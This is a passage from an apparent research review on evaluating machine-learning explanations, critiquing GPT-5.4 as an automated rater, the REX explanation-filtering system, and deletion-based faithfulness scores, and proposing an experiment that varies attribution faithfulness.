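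That figure combines four explanations and eight qualities into 32 pairs of averages, so it mixes agreement about which qualities score higher with agreement about which explanations do. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the correlation will be high even if their ratings and GPT-5.4's differ on which explanation is clearer. Choosing between explanations requires agreement within each quality. Those correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but each rests on only four explanations. Two random rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, so these correlations are too uncertain to support a verdict either way. The check also averaged over the four roles, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can reproduce a manager's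 answers.

The faithfulness ratings are also doubtful because GPT-5.4 could not run the model. It saw the explanation and a description of the case, but had no direct way to tell whether the explanation was accurate. Its faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with a removal test. They depended heavily on the explanation method, which the prompt named, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the reputation of SHAP or LIME. Presenting the same scores under a different method's name would test this. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their system for large-scale screening alongside studies with people. It can show which explanations people may like, but the studies by Hase and Bansal and by Buçinca and colleagues give little reason to think those explanations will help.

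In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) predict *judgements* of whether an explanation is good enough to show. Their system, REX, is trained on explanations labelled as good or poor. When it predicts that an explanation will be poor, it withholds both the explanation and the model's prediction, and a person or another model handles the case. On five datasets, the probability that REX scored a good explanation above a poor one was between 0.67 and 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. REX beat every alternative they tried, including withholding the predictions the model was least sure of.

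In these five tests, a formula assigned the labels. An explanation counted as good if it wasn't among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, and if it agreed with a list of features that should matter. REX received the faithfulness and stability scores as inputs, so it already had the information behind two of the three criteria. Stradiotti and colleagues also collected 1,050 explanations with five human annotations each, which allow a more independent test.

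Filtering by plausibility can also hide useful evidence. When a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful heatmap looks wrong, and REX may withhold it along with the prediction. This protects the user from a prediction made for a bad reason. But the developer should inspect the withheld cases, because they may be the best sign that the model needs fixing.

### When an explanation serves as evidence

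Defenders of faithfulness scores can reply that the scores are meant to measure whether an explanation describes the model accurately, not whether it helps people. An auditor who uses an explanation to argue that a lender's model ignores race needs the explanation to be true, whether or not it helps loan officers make decisions. An engineer who retrains an image classifier because a heatmap highlighted snow in the photos will waste the effort if the model never used the snow.

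Choosing explanations by how people respond to them can be dangerous, because misleading explanations can make people trust a model more than truthful ones do. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

The control heatmaps in the two main studies also suggest that faithfulness matters more for some tasks than others. When people had to predict what the model would do, heatmaps made without the model didn't help in any setting, while several real explanations did. An explanation has to contain information about the model to help with that task. When people had to judge whether a label was correct, a heatmap made without the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. That task depends on what is in the photograph, so anything that draws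 attention to the right object might help.

This reply justifies requiring faithfulness, but not relying on a deletion score. The weak relationship that Colin and colleagues found could mean that more faithful heatmaps aren't more useful, or that deletion measures faithfulness badly. The second possibility is serious because removal tests have known biases. The impossibility theorem also means that even an attribution that satisfies the theorem's axioms may not answer the auditor's question. Running the model on changed inputs may give better evidence.

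A better experiment would vary faithfulness directly instead of comparing a few existing methods. Researchers could take a model with a known rule and make several versions of a correct attribution, with none, a quarter, half or all of its values shuffled among the features. They would compute the automatic scores for each version and randomly assign each participant to see one version and either predict the model's output or make decisions with the model's help. Because every version would have the same format and the same set of values, the results would show how much accuracy people lose as an explanation becomes less faithful, and whether the automatic scores fall as people's accuracy does.
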